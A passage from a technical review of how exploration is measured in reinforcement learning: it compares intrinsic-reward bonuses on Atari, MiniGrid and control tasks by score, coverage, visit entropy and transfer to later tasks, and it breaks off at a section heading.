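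All seven bonuses lowered the score in Gravitar. Only RND raised it in Montezuma's Revenge, from 43 to 160. In Seaquest, five of the seven raised it, and the best, E3B, raised it from 942 to 8,691. Yuan and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards generally help in hard exploration games. Their table supports this only in part, because the agent with a bonus scored higher in 11 of the 35 comparisons. The large gains in Seaquest make the bonuses look better on average than in a count of wins.

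*Craftax* (2024) introduced a harder game related to Crafter, with nine floors and 65 achievements, and gave each agent a billion steps. None of RND, ICM and E3B improved on plain PPO, and E3B significantly lowered the reward. The researchers suspect that rewards in Craftax are frequent enough for an agent to learn without an exploration bonus, and that adding one may only distract it.

Exploration bonuses help more where an agent would almost never find the reward by luck. In one hard maze, Yuan and colleagues found that PPO without a bonus failed to reach the goal, while agents with a bonus sometimes reached it. When the maze changed between episodes, some layouts put the goal near the start. Plain PPO then succeeded about half the time, and the bonuses gave no significant advantage.

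New exploration bonuses still show their largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) compared three versions of RND on four Atari games, using PPO as the learner for each. The new version's advantage was clearest in Montezuma's Revenge, where it kept improving after the others had levelled off. In Frogger, it was only competitive with them.

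*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately used a mix of easy and hard games, citing the work of Taïga and colleagues. RND performed about as well as the paper's new method in Breakout, Pong and Q\*bert. In Gravitar, RND had a large early lead but lost it. The paper concedes that the exact reason for an agent's performance in Atari is "hard to discern".

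### Hard exploration for which learner?

Whether a game counts as a "hard exploration game" depends on the learner as well as the game. Bellemare and colleagues' classification reflected the failure of one learner, DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration, to reach a high score. Taïga and colleagues argue that a stronger learner calls for a new classification. Rainbow with the same simple exploration does as well as any method in Freeway, and in Venture it scores higher than the human average that Burda and colleagues reported.

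Taïga and colleagues suggest that the bonuses may have added so little partly because of how Rainbow reuses past transitions. DQN stores transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, while Rainbow more often samples the transitions that its current estimates fit badly. If an agent finds a reward by chance once in a million steps, DQN will rarely train on that transition again. Rainbow can train on it many times, so it can learn from the reward without a bonus to lead the agent back. If this explanation is right, Rainbow's higher scores come partly from learning more from what the agent finds, not from searching more widely.

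The experiments by Yuan and Taïga let readers compare the effect of the learner with that of the bonus, because both groups published scores after 100 million frames with sticky actions.

| Game | PPO, no bonus | PPO, best of seven bonuses | Rainbow, epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 1,060 | 836 | 1,763 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43 | 160 | 780 |
| Private Eye | 88 | 1,077 | 12,285 |
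| Seaquest | 942 | 8,691 | 9,606 |
| Venture | 392 | 545 | 1,541 |

Rainbow without a bonus outscored PPO with the best bonus in all five games. The scores come from different laboratories with different set-ups, so the exact gaps mean little, but changing the learner evidently mattered more than adding a bonus. The two groups also disagree about Seaquest, which Yuan and colleagues list among the hard exploration games and Taïga and colleagues call easy.

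Another example is DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). It learns a model of the game and trains its policy on imagined play inside that model. DreamerV2 has no explicit exploration mechanism, but in Montezuma's Revenge it roughly matched the score that Taïga and colleagues reported for ICM on Rainbow. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the model may generalise better, allow more policy updates or smooth out the sparse rewards, none of which would require the agent to seek novelty.

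This result needs qualifying, since ICM was the weakest of the four bonuses in that game, with about half of RND's score. Hafner and colleagues also lowered the discount factor for Montezuma's Revenge because this raised the score, and DreamerV2's training objective includes a small reward for varied actions. Still, an agent that does not seek novelty can score as well as one that does, so equal scores are not evidence of equal exploration.

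A bonus can also help some agents more than others. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) added E3B to agents with six kinds of memory network. In one grid-world memory task, three of the networks succeeded only 50% of the time without the bonus, the same rate as an agent that ignores the cue it should remember. With the bonus, all three reached the maximum, while two others gained proportionally less. Testing E3B with only one of these networks could have made it seem either essential or almost irrelevant, depending on the network.

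### Training length and tuning

The ranking can also depend on when training stops. These are Taïga and colleagues' scores in Private Eye at three points in training.

| Frames | Epsilon-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 128 | 320 | 949 | 680 | 12,156 |
| 100 million | 12,285 | 3,372 | 10,081 | 26,765 | 13,567 |
| 200 million | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 |

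PixelCNN led by a wide margin at 100 million frames but was fourth of these five at 200 million. Epsilon-greedy went from last to a close second. A comparison that ended at 100 million frames would therefore have had a different winner, though some of these changes are probably luck, since each method had five runs.

Taïga and colleagues extended some of the runs to a billion frames to see whether the bonuses needed more time. Scores kept rising in the easier games, but in the hard ones most levelled off or fell, and only RND in Montezuma's Revenge benefited.

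Some methods may need far more play than most laboratories can run. Hou and colleagues reimplemented Never Give Up (NGU), which combines novelty over the agent's lifetime with novelty within an episode. Their version earned no points in Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million steps. The published NGU results came from 35 billion frames, according to Yuan and colleagues, so the zero is weak evidence of how well the method explores with that much play.

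Tuning matters at least as much, especially the weight β on the bonus. *Hyper* (2024) illustrates this with a room that has two goals, one better than the other. With a β of 0.01, the agent settled for the worse goal because the bonus was too small to keep it exploring. The paper concludes that researchers almost always need to search over a wide range of weights. *Position* (2024), which argues that benchmarking is a limited research tool, reports a similar experiment in a world of four rooms with six weights from 0 to 5. A larger weight led the agent to spread its visits more evenly over states and actions, strongly at first and more weakly later. Comparing only scores at a single weight would have shown whether the bonus worked at that weight, but not why.

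A good setting in one game can be a bad one in another. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) found that the ranking of batch sizes (the amount of data in each training update) can completely reverse between two Atari games. To check whether tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made their bonuses too strong for easier games, Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. CTS improved in Seaquest, but neither method improved in easy games outside the new tuning set.

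In that second search, the best weight for both methods was the smallest one the researchers tried, and for RND it was the same weight as before. An even smaller bonus might have scored higher, which would mean that the best bonus in these games was close to zero.

Less visible implementation choices can affect scores just as much. Yuan and colleagues found that RND scored zero in Super Mario Bros. unless they rescaled its observations using the observations' running mean and spread. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported that RIDE, a bonus for large changes in the state, reached a return of 0.25 in a grid world with a locked door, while ICM and RND got zero. Using their own code and PPO, Yuan and colleagues got 0.6 for both ICM and RND but only 0.12 for RIDE, less than the 0.37 that PPO reached without any bonus.

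Researchers have no agreed way to make tuning fair. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids an extensive search and gives each method common settings from existing code. This prevents a researcher from tuning a new method more than its rivals, but it favours methods whose usual settings happen to suit the test. Giving every method the same tuning budget does not solve the problem either, because *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers policy learning in general, found that the size of the budget can materially change which algorithm performs best.

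### Choosing methods by score

Researchers can use the game score to decide which versions of an agent to keep, even when the agents train without it. Yuan and colleagues trained agents in Super Mario Bros. on intrinsic reward alone, varied five implementation details, and recorded which configuration performed best in the game for each type of intrinsic reward.

Selection of this kind weakens the score as an evaluation proxy. Suppose that score and quality of exploration have a correlation of $r$ across many candidate methods, and that both follow a bell curve. If a method's score is $z_S$ standard deviations above average, its expected quality of exploration, also in standard deviations above average, is

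$$\mathbb{E}[z_X \mid z_S] = r\,z_S.$$

If a method scores 2 standard deviations above average, the pooled correlation of 0.54 from Matusch and colleagues' study implies that its exploration would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average. Their correlation of 0.19 for Montezuma's Revenge implies about 0.4. These numbers are only illustrative because the correlations describe seven agents, not a large pool of methods. But the harder researchers select for score, the more of the winner's advantage comes from other things that raise score, such as longer survival or a bonus that happens to suit one game's layout.

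Luck can also inflate the score of a tuned method. Taïga and colleagues tried eight settings for CTS and listed values that allow up to 54 combinations for ICM, but left NoisyNets untuned. If all of a method's settings were equally good and their average scores differed only by chance, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 8 would on average score $1.4\sigma$ too high and the best of 54 about $2.3\sigma$ too high. Researchers can remove this error by rerunning the best setting with new random seeds, but that doesn't help if the setting suits only the game on which they chose it.

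The Arcade Learning Environment's designers expected researchers to tune on a few games and test on the rest. Exploration researchers came to tune on Montezuma's Revenge and test on a handful of other hard games. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that researchers in the wider field of reinforcement learning also tune for each environment and pick subsets of environments to test on.

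The choice of baseline can also depend on score. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested ICM, RND and a third intrinsic reward on grid-world tasks with a locked door, and included only ICM in its main comparison because it scored best. Choosing the strongest baseline is a fair way to test a new method, but the same rule applied to Taïga and colleagues' results in Montezuma's Revenge would have led to RND, which scored almost twice as much as ICM.

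Even with every game included, the ranking depends on how researchers combine the scores. Hafner and colleagues compared Rainbow with IQN, another agent based on DQN, over 55 games. Rainbow had the higher median score relative to a professional player (1.47 to 1.29), but IQN had the higher mean score relative to the human world record (0.21 to 0.17).

Taïga and colleagues found that exploration bonuses that did better in Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse across the full set of games. We would expect this if researchers had spent years selecting bonuses that suited that one game. The result doesn't prove that they did, because bonuses may be of little use in most Atari games, however researchers choose them. Tuning the bonuses on other games did not fix the problem, so if selection is to blame, it probably affected their design and not just their settings.

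### When the aim is to solve the game

Many researchers would reply that score is the right measure because exploration is only a means to getting an agent that plays well. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) build a method on this view in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*. They argue that exploration matters because it leads to higher rewards on later attempts, and that an agent with only one attempt should take the action it believes is best.

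They give the example of two levers, only one of which pays 1. The agent believes that the second lever is the paying one with probability 0.75. With one attempt, it should always pull the second lever, for an expected reward of 0.75. Now suppose it gets two attempts, only the better result counts, and it must pull the second lever with the same probability $p$ each time. Its expected reward is

$$0.75\,\big(1-(1-p)^2\big) + 0.25\,\big(1-p^2\big),$$

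which is highest at $p = 0.75$, where it equals about 0.81. The agent now tries the less likely lever a quarter of the time, although nobody rewards it for novelty. Nishimori and colleagues turned this idea into a version of PPO without an exploration bonus. It outperformed PPO with a bonus for random actions on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, and was competitive with a tuned version of it on Craftax.

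The results of Taïga and colleagues show that a researcher with a strong learning algorithm should not expect an exploration bonus to raise the score in most Atari games. This is useful to someone who wants points, but it does not show that epsilon-greedy agents explore as much of those games as agents with a bonus, because the study did not measure where the agents went.

*Craftax* shows how score and exploration can differ. The E3B agent's bonus lowered its total reward, but the agent ate a plant, perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter, more often than any other agent. The researchers take this as a sign that the bonus led the agent to explore different parts of the game. PPO with a memory network performed strongly by going underground for more valuable achievements, but it ignored the plant.

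## Counting the places and observations an agent has reached

Researchers can also ignore the score and record where an agent goes. Bellemare and colleagues did this for Montezuma's Revenge in 2016, in the experiments that introduced pseudo-counts. The game stores the current room number in one byte of the console's memory, which the researchers read at every step but the agent could not access. They used it to map the agent's "known world", the rooms it had entered at least once. After 50 million frames, an agent with an exploration bonus had entered 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without one.

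The maps could show exploration that was not apparent from the agent's performance. Bellemare and colleagues had changed the learning algorithm so that the agent based its estimates of future reward partly on the rewards it went on to collect. Without this change, the agent with the bonus still explored far more than the agent without one, but its estimates became unreliable and its play quickly deteriorated.

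A room count needs a game that is divided into rooms and a way to read the room number. It also doesn't measure what an agent does inside a room. To leave the first room, the agent must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. An agent that has learned everything except the last step has a count of one, the same as an agent that never moved. The game has three levels of 24 rooms each, but the stored room number only runs from 0 to 23, so the count can't exceed 24 and the number alone can't show that an agent has reached a second level.

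*Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) gives a formula for coverage that fits rooms and many other things. Let $b$ be a rule that assigns each state $s$ to a bin, such as a room or a square on a grid. Coverage at step $t$ is the number of different bins the agent has visited so far:

$$C_t = \big|\{\, b(s_\tau) : 0 \le \tau \le t \,\}\big|.$$

This number treats a bin visited once the same as one visited a thousand times.

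### Positions, views and the time to a reward

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared several measures in four MiniGrid tasks. The agent had to cross an empty room, fetch a key and unlock a door, find a goal among four rooms, or open a red door before a blue one. The layout changed between episodes in all but the empty room. The agent saw a patch of 7 by 7 cells, either as a code for the contents of each cell or as a small colour image. Each method used PPO and trained for 40 million frames with five random seeds.

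*Position coverage* is the share of grid positions the agent has visited during training:

$$\frac{N_{\text{visited}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

To use this measure, the researcher has to know which positions an agent could reach. When the maze layout changes every episode, the measure also pools positions from many mazes, so a high value does not mean that the agent got far in any one of them.

*Observation coverage* counts the distinct views the agent has seen, so it needs no map. It can misrepresent movement, because an agent that turns on the spot may see several views, while many positions in the empty room look identical. Kayal and colleagues divided each method's count by the highest count any method achieved, so a value of 100% means only that no other method in the study did better.

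They also recorded *policy entropy*, which measures how random the agent's choices are among its seven actions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{7} p(a_j \mid s_t)\,\log p(a_j \mid s_t).$$

Policy entropy can be computed from the agent's action probabilities alone, but it doesn't measure where the actions lead. An agent that presses buttons uniformly at random has the maximum entropy, $\log 7$.

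The last measure was the time to the first, second and third reward. If $n_t$ is the number of rewards the agent has found by frame $t$, the time to reward $k$ is

$$T_k = \min\{\, t : n_t \ge k \,\}.$$

Measuring the time to the first reward requires no map either, but the result depends heavily on luck. If an agent has a small chance $p$ of reaching the goal in each episode, the number of episodes it needs averages $1/p$, with a standard deviation almost as large. An average over five runs then has a standard error of about 45% of the mean. In the empty room, ICM found the first reward after about 8,900 frames on average (standard deviation about 3,600), and plain PPO after about 15,500 (standard deviation about 7,100). The difference between these averages is tiny compared with the full run of 40 million frames.

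### High coverage with a low return

The four intrinsic rewards in the study were a count bonus called State Count, ICM, a reward for random actions called Max Entropy, and DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need". DIAYN tries to teach an agent a set of distinguishable skills. At the start of each episode it draws a skill label $z$, here one of ten, and the agent acts according to that label throughout. A second network, the discriminator $q$, tries to guess the label from the state the agent reaches. The reward is

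$$i_t = \log q(z \mid s_{t+1}) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the label. With ten equally likely labels, the reward is 0 when the discriminator can only guess and about 2.3 when it is certain. The agent therefore earns reward for going where the discriminator can recognise its skill, whether or not the place is new.

When the agents saw codes for the cells, State Count reached the highest return in all four tasks with the fewest frames. It also covered the grid quickly, and maps of its visits in fixed layouts showed the most even spread. Higher coverage seemed to go with higher task reward.

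DIAYN was an exception to this pattern. After fine-tuning on the task reward, it had the highest coverage of both observations and positions in every task except the empty room, but it generally had the worst return of the four methods. In the key-and-door task, DIAYN never reached the goal during its first phase of training, which used no task reward, and it was the last method to find the goal after fine-tuning. Its visits were also uneven, as it tended to linger in corners or stay within certain regions.

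Kayal and colleagues suggest that DIAYN sought out many different views because the cell codes made them easy to tell apart. Success may also have limited the other agents' coverage. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that keeps failing has longer episodes in which to find new views. State Count's policy also soon became less random as it learned the task.

The comparison of returns was somewhat uneven, because DIAYN trained on the task reward for only 15 million frames, after 25 million without it. Kayal and colleagues also chose the weights for DIAYN and Max Entropy by the return they produced. Choosing them by coverage instead might have changed the results.

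The methods ranked differently again when compared by time to reward. DIAYN in its first phase found the goal fastest in the four-room task. In the key-and-door task, Max Entropy found its first reward sooner than ICM but took longer to reach its third, so finding a reward quickly did not mean that the agent had learned to return to it.

### How evenly an agent spreads its visits

Entropy can distinguish an agent that visits every place regularly from one that has been everywhere only once. The calculation is the same as for input entropy, but uses the share of time $p(s)$ that the agent spends in each state $s$ instead of on each image.

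Suppose agents P and Q have both found all four rooms of a small game. P spends 32% of its time in each of three rooms and 4% in the fourth, while Q spends 85% of its time in one room and 5% in each of the others.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms found | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy of visits | 1.22 | 0.59 |
| Average steps to return to a room | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Share of time in the least visited room | 4% | 5% |

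The room count can't separate the two agents. Entropy favours P, but Q gives more time to its most neglected room.

The return times come from a result used by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, a simulation study in the journal *Open Mind*. An agent that spends a share $p(s)$ of its time in a state takes $1/p(s)$ steps on average to come back to it. The average over $N$ states,

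$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \frac{1}{p(s)},$$

is lowest when the agent visits all of them equally often. This is a practical reason to value even visits, since an agent that leaves no state alone for long will soon notice if something valuable appears there.

To measure how evenly an agent spreads its visits, a researcher needs a full record of them and enough steps for the shares of visits to stabilize. But an even spread does not guarantee that the agent learned much, as Viteri and colleagues' proofs about novelty rewards show.

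### Three goals of curiosity

Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents that each sought one of six intrinsic rewards, and scored them on three goals, with lower scores being better. The score for *state discovery* was the share of states still unvisited after a given number of steps. The score for *model accuracy* was the difference between the agent's estimated probabilities of where each action leads and the true ones. The score for *uniform state visitation* was the difference between the agent's visit frequencies and an even spread.

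The environments were generated networks of 100 states, arranged as rooms and corridors. Some had a sink, a room that many actions lead into, just as dying in a video game returns the player to the start. Others had a source, a room with direct links to distant places, or a room where actions had random results. For the main comparison, the researchers averaged results over 50 networks of each type, with 2,000 steps in each.

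The best intrinsic reward depended on both the goal and the environment. Across 135 variations, information gain did best on average at state discovery and model accuracy, while novelty did best at uniform visitation. But in networks with a sink, novelty was also best at state discovery. Agents seeking information gain tried every action, and many actions returned them to the sink.

In another test, the researchers kept a sink and changed only how the remaining states branched. When these states formed a single line, novelty was among the best rewards for state discovery. When they formed a tree, it was among the worst, because the agent sometimes preferred an action that led to a rarely visited state over one it had never tried, and so missed whole branches. Whether an experiment favored novelty could therefore depend on which of these environments it used.

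The novelty reward did well at uniform visitation partly because of how it is defined. The reward for a state was $-\log p(s)$, and its long-run average is the entropy of visits, which is highest when visits are spread evenly across states. Gruaz and colleagues also tuned the randomness of each agent's choices separately for every combination of reward, goal and type of environment, so the novelty agent that did well at one goal was not always the one that did well at another.

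A fixed mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three goals, which is encouraging for anyone who has to choose a reward without knowing the environment. But these agents had perfect memory and planned with an explicit table of all 100 states, and Gruaz and colleagues leave open how the results would change for more limited agents.

They then tested whether doing well on these goals helped agents find an extrinsic reward. They placed the reward in a random state, either from the start or after 2,000 steps. They ran two versions of the late condition and told the agent where the reward was in only one of them. The agents' rankings on state discovery closely matched their rankings on finding a reward that was there from the start. Similarly, model accuracy corresponded to reaching a late reward whose location was announced, and uniform visitation to finding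 one that appeared without notice.

The first match is almost guaranteed by the random placement. If the reward is equally likely to be in any of $N$ states, the chance that the agent has found it by step $t$ is

$$P(\text{found by } t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C_t]}{N},$$

which is the expected share of states it has visited. A game designer does not place points at random, so this relationship need not hold in Atari games.

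### Coverage and reward in control tasks

*Multi-Horizon Future Discovery* compared coverage with reward in three simulated control tasks, where an agent swings up a pole on a cart, catches a ball in a cup or spins an object with a finger. To measure coverage, the researchers made a grid from two physical quantities in each task and counted the cells each agent visited. The paper introduces HTC², which gives an agent intrinsic reward for reaching states, up to 16 steps after an action, that its model does not yet match well with that action. The agents trained on the task reward and an exploration bonus together, not on the bonus alone.

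| Method | Pole: cells | Pole: reward | Ball: cells | Ball: reward | Finger: cells | Finger: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTC² | 4,320 | 580 | 2,655 | 959 | 5,542 | 965 |
| ICM | 3,862 | 127 | 2,681 | 940 | 5,429 | 958 |
| RIDE | 3,760 | 0 | 2,732 | 964 | 5,412 | 956 |
| E3B | 3,385 | 0 | 2,665 | 946 | 5,514 | 928 |

In all three tasks, the method with the highest final coverage also had the highest final reward. Among the other methods, higher coverage often did not come with higher reward. In the pole task, RIDE visited 87% of the cells and earned no reward. The grid recorded the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds, so an agent could visit the upright cells by letting the pole swing past without balancing it. ICM's average reward of 127 evidently comes from one successful run out of four, since its standard deviation exactly matches one reward of about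 507 and three of zero.

In the ball task, HTC² had the lowest coverage but the second-highest reward. In the finger task, the order of the methods depends on when they are measured. Averaged over all of training, the ranking by coverage was the exact reverse of the ranking by reward.

These disagreements are weak evidence that coverage and reward conflict. The gaps in the ball and finger tasks are small, and although the paper reports four seeds, the standard deviations of the cell counts in those two tasks all match what two runs would give. The gaps in the pole task are larger, but HTC² filled all 4,320 cells in every run, so the measure could not show whether it would have explored further on a larger or finer grid.

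### Deciding which differences count

All these measures require someone to decide which states count as different. If states are grouped too coarsely, the measure misses discoveries, as a room count misses the key. If they are grouped too finely, it counts trivial changes as discoveries, as when the random agent in Minecraft raised its input entropy by turning the camera.

*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) attributes the drop in score that a prediction-error bonus caused in Q\*bert to the change of colour between levels. The levels have the same structure and objective, but the new colours made the second level look completely new to the agent. A count of distinct coloured screens would also treat that level as new, and would credit the agent with a lot of exploration for finishing one level.

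Sasikumar's remedy is to compare states by the features the agent uses to predict its future reward. This makes sense for an agent that is trying to score. But a measure of exploration built this way would again depend on the score, because the features that matter would be those that help predict points.

State Count's performance in MiniGrid depended heavily on how states were grouped. It did best when it could count the codes for the cells. For colour images, Kayal and colleagues used a version called SimHash, which reduces each image to 16 binary digits and counts how often each of the 65,536 possible combinations occurs. The bonus rule was the same, but the agent performed poorly in most of the tasks. Kayal and colleagues think the digits failed to capture the features that mattered.

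Even after the researcher has chosen the states, some may matter more than others. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, make this choice explicit by giving each pair $i$ of a state and an action a weight $w_i$ for its importance or difficulty. If $d_i$ is the share of time the agent spends on that pair, their measure of coverage is

$$U_1 = \sum_i w_i \ln d_i, \qquad U_\rho = -\frac{1}{\rho-1}\sum_i d_i\Big(\frac{w_i}{d_i}\Big)^{\rho} \quad \text{for } \rho > 1.$$

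The number $\rho$ sets how much the measure concentrates on neglected pairs. As $\rho$ grows, the measure comes to depend only on the largest ratio $w_i/d_i$, which belongs to the pair most neglected relative to its weight.

The choice of $\rho$ and the choice of weights can each change which agent ranks higher. With equal weights on the rooms, agent P ranks above agent Q at $\rho = 1$, but Q ranks above P when $\rho$ is very large. If the room that P neglects gets a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3, P's largest ratio is 2.5 and Q's is 6, so P ranks higher in both cases. Gu and colleagues take the weights as given, and the mathematics doesn't determine which weights are right.

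Many of these measures also require information that only someone with access to the simulator's internals has. Bellemare and colleagues needed the console's memory, the control study needed the simulator's physical variables, and position coverage needs a list of reachable positions. This is acceptable in a benchmark, where the researcher has access to information that the agent lacks. In an unfamiliar environment, the total number of places is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of them an agent has reached.

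Pseudo-counts avoid this problem because they need only the agent's observations. Bellemare and colleagues checked them against real counts in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. By the end of the test, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts correctly showed that it had been at the top less often, and they grew roughly in proportion to the real counts. But they were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between the two places was wrong.

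## Testing what the agent learned from exploring

Room counts and entropy describe what an agent did while exploring, but researchers can instead test what exploring enables it to do afterwards. They train the agent without extrinsic reward, then train it briefly on a task with a reward and measure how well it performs. An agent that explored widely but learned nothing useful should do badly on this test.

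Someone has to choose the tasks. If a researcher picks $K$ of them, the grade of an exploration method $m$ has a form like

$$G(m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{J_k(m)}{J_k^{\text{ref}}},$$

where $J_k(m)$ is the score on task $k$ after the further training and $J_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference agent that trained on the task from the start. Each $J_k$ is an ordinary score, so the evaluation still relies on a proxy. In the corridor with coins, agent Y would do well if the later task were to fetch a coin from cell 2, where it already goes. Agent X would do better if the coin were in cell 20, which Y has never seen. Averaging over several tasks makes the grade depend less on any one of them, but the researcher still decides which tasks count.

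### Early transfer tests in Doom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2017 with VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. It received a reward of 1 for finding the vest and nothing otherwise. In the hardest version, it started about 350 steps from the vest by the best route. An agent without curiosity never found the vest from there, while one trained on both curiosity and the vest reward achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs.

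The researchers then trained an agent on curiosity alone in a different map, with different wall textures, before moving it to the nine rooms and rewarding it for finding the vest. This agent learned faster and earned more reward than the agent that had started in the nine rooms with rewards for both curiosity and finding the vest. It couldn't have been remembering the layout, so it must have learned something more general, such as walking along corridors instead of bumping into walls.

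The comparison agent had no practice in the first map. The test therefore shows that curious practice was better than none, but not how much of the benefit came from exploring widely rather than from learning to see and walk. An agent that was curious about raw pixels failed the test. Its failure is weak evidence about what it had learned, because the agent also never found the vest when it trained in the nine rooms from the start.

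Pathak and colleagues also moved agents between levels of Super Mario Bros., this time training them on curiosity alone throughout. They measured how far Mario got.

| Training | Distance in Level 2 | Distance in Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations in the new level | 466 | 97.5 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| New level only, 3.5 million (Level 2) or 5 million (Level 3) | 455.5 | 42.2 |

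The result depends on when the researcher runs the test. Right after training on Level 1, the agent did well in Level 3 and badly in Level 2. After further training, it did well in Level 2 but much worse than before in Level 3. Pathak and colleagues think the agent could not get past a difficult point in Level 3 and had already learned to predict everything before it. The agent received almost no curiosity reward, and its policy slowly degenerated.

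In their 2018 Mario tests, Burda and colleagues also used curiosity as the only training signal, and found stronger transfer from Level 1-1 to Level 1-2 than to Level 1-3. These results show that exploring one level can help an agent explore another, but not that it helps with a task someone else sets. Like Pathak and colleagues, they blame weak transfer on a change from day to night colours. But Pathak and colleagues say the second level is the dark one, and Burda and colleagues say it is the third, so we can't compare their results level by level.

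### A benchmark with twelve later tasks

In URLB, a benchmark that Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent controls one of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm. It explores for up to 2 million steps, then gets 100,000 steps to adapt to each of four tasks for that body. The walker has to stand, walk, flip and run, while the arm has to reach four different places. The researchers save copies of the agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of exploring to see whether more exploration helps.

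Laskin and colleagues considered grading agents by the diversity of the data they collected, but thought a general measure of diversity would be hard to find. They compared eight intrinsic rewards, including ICM, RND, APT and DIAYN, using the same learning algorithm for each. None of the eight solved the benchmark.

A year later, agents that learn from images had come close to solving the benchmark. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) reported these scores as percentages of a reference agent's score.

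| Agent | World model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, no reward-free training | No | 17.7% |
| Disagreement, the best of Laskin's eight | No | 39.0% |
| DreamerV2, no reward-free training | Yes | 28.2% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore with the new adaptation method | Yes | 88.9% |
| LBS with the new adaptation method | Yes | 93.6% |

Disagreement, Plan2Explore and LBS all reward an agent for seeking what it does not yet know. Changing how the Plan2Explore agent adapted to the tasks raised its score by about 12 points, even though its exploration reward stayed the same. Switching from Plan2Explore to LBS added about 5 more points. The score therefore measures how well an agent uses its experience as well as how well it explored.

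Rajeswar and colleagues explain why the world model matters so much. An agent without one keeps its policy and its estimates of future reward, both learned from an intrinsic reward that the new task does not use. A world model describes what actions do, which stays true when the reward changes. With a world model, longer exploration improved results for every category of intrinsic reward. Without one, it improved results only for rewards based on prediction error or uncertainty, and only slightly.

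The best way to explore also depended on the agent's body. Rewards for prediction error and for varied data worked better with the walker and the four-legged robot, while random actions and rewards for distinct skills worked better with the arm. A benchmark with only arm tasks would have made random actions look like one of the better ways to explore.

The new adaptation method also uses information about the tasks. The agent keeps its exploring policy for the walker and the four-legged robot, where reward is frequent, but discards it for the arm, where reward is sparse. A policy that has learned to keep moving the arm away from its starting position may move it past the target.

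### The final policy and the data it leaves behind

An agent can discover many places during training and still end up with a policy that stays in a few of them. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVER, a method designed to prevent this by training the final policy itself to cover as much as possible. ROVER tries to make the agent unlikely to be in similar states at two randomly chosen moments, with early moments more likely to be chosen than late ones.

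ROVER uses a learned model of the environment to estimate where a policy will go. In this model, any action without data leads to an imaginary extra state that carries a penalty. When this state was removed in a severe test where the model learned only from the latest batch of data, the policy kept going back and forth between the first few rooms.

Pratticò and colleagues tested ROVER in small grid mazes. After exploring, the agent was given a task with a reward of −1 per step until it reached a goal. In a maze of two rooms, agents that started from a ROVER policy learned faster than those that started from RND, APT or two other methods, or from scratch. In a longer maze, agents that started from scratch did much worse when the goal was further away, while distance made little difference to those that started from ROVER's policy. But that policy gave no significant advantage when the reward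 at every step reflected the agent's distance from the goal, so exploring first helped only in the tasks where the reward was hard to find.

The researchers also trained new agents on the data each method had collected, with no further play. They used two learning algorithms, CQL, which discourages actions that are rare in the data, and DDPG, which does not. The table shows average returns for goals in the fourth and fifth rooms of a five-room maze. A return of −300 means the agent never reached the goal.

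| Source of data | CQL, room 4 | CQL, room 5 | DDPG, room 4 | DDPG, room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROVER | −21 | −26 | −140.6 | −221.7 |
| CIC | −21 | −300 | −100.7 | −143.4 |
| RND | −300 | −300 | −300 | −300 |

CIC, a method that learns distinct skills, visited the rooms more evenly. ROVER made more visits near the start and along the routes to distant rooms, which produced data that suits CQL. Which method explored better therefore depends on which algorithm learns from the data, although CIC's lead with DDPG is uncertain because results varied greatly between runs. Data from random actions also worked surprisingly well. In the two-room maze, CQL usually reached the second room with this data, but never with data from RND, APT or SMM, another method that aims for even coverage.

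Pratticò and colleagues say they built the mazes to expose a failure of existing methods, in which the policy swings from one region to another. The mazes therefore demonstrate well what ROVER fixes, but they are a poor basis for a general ranking of methods. ROVER has so far worked only in simple environments with a small set of discrete actions.

### What a perfect exploiter could earn

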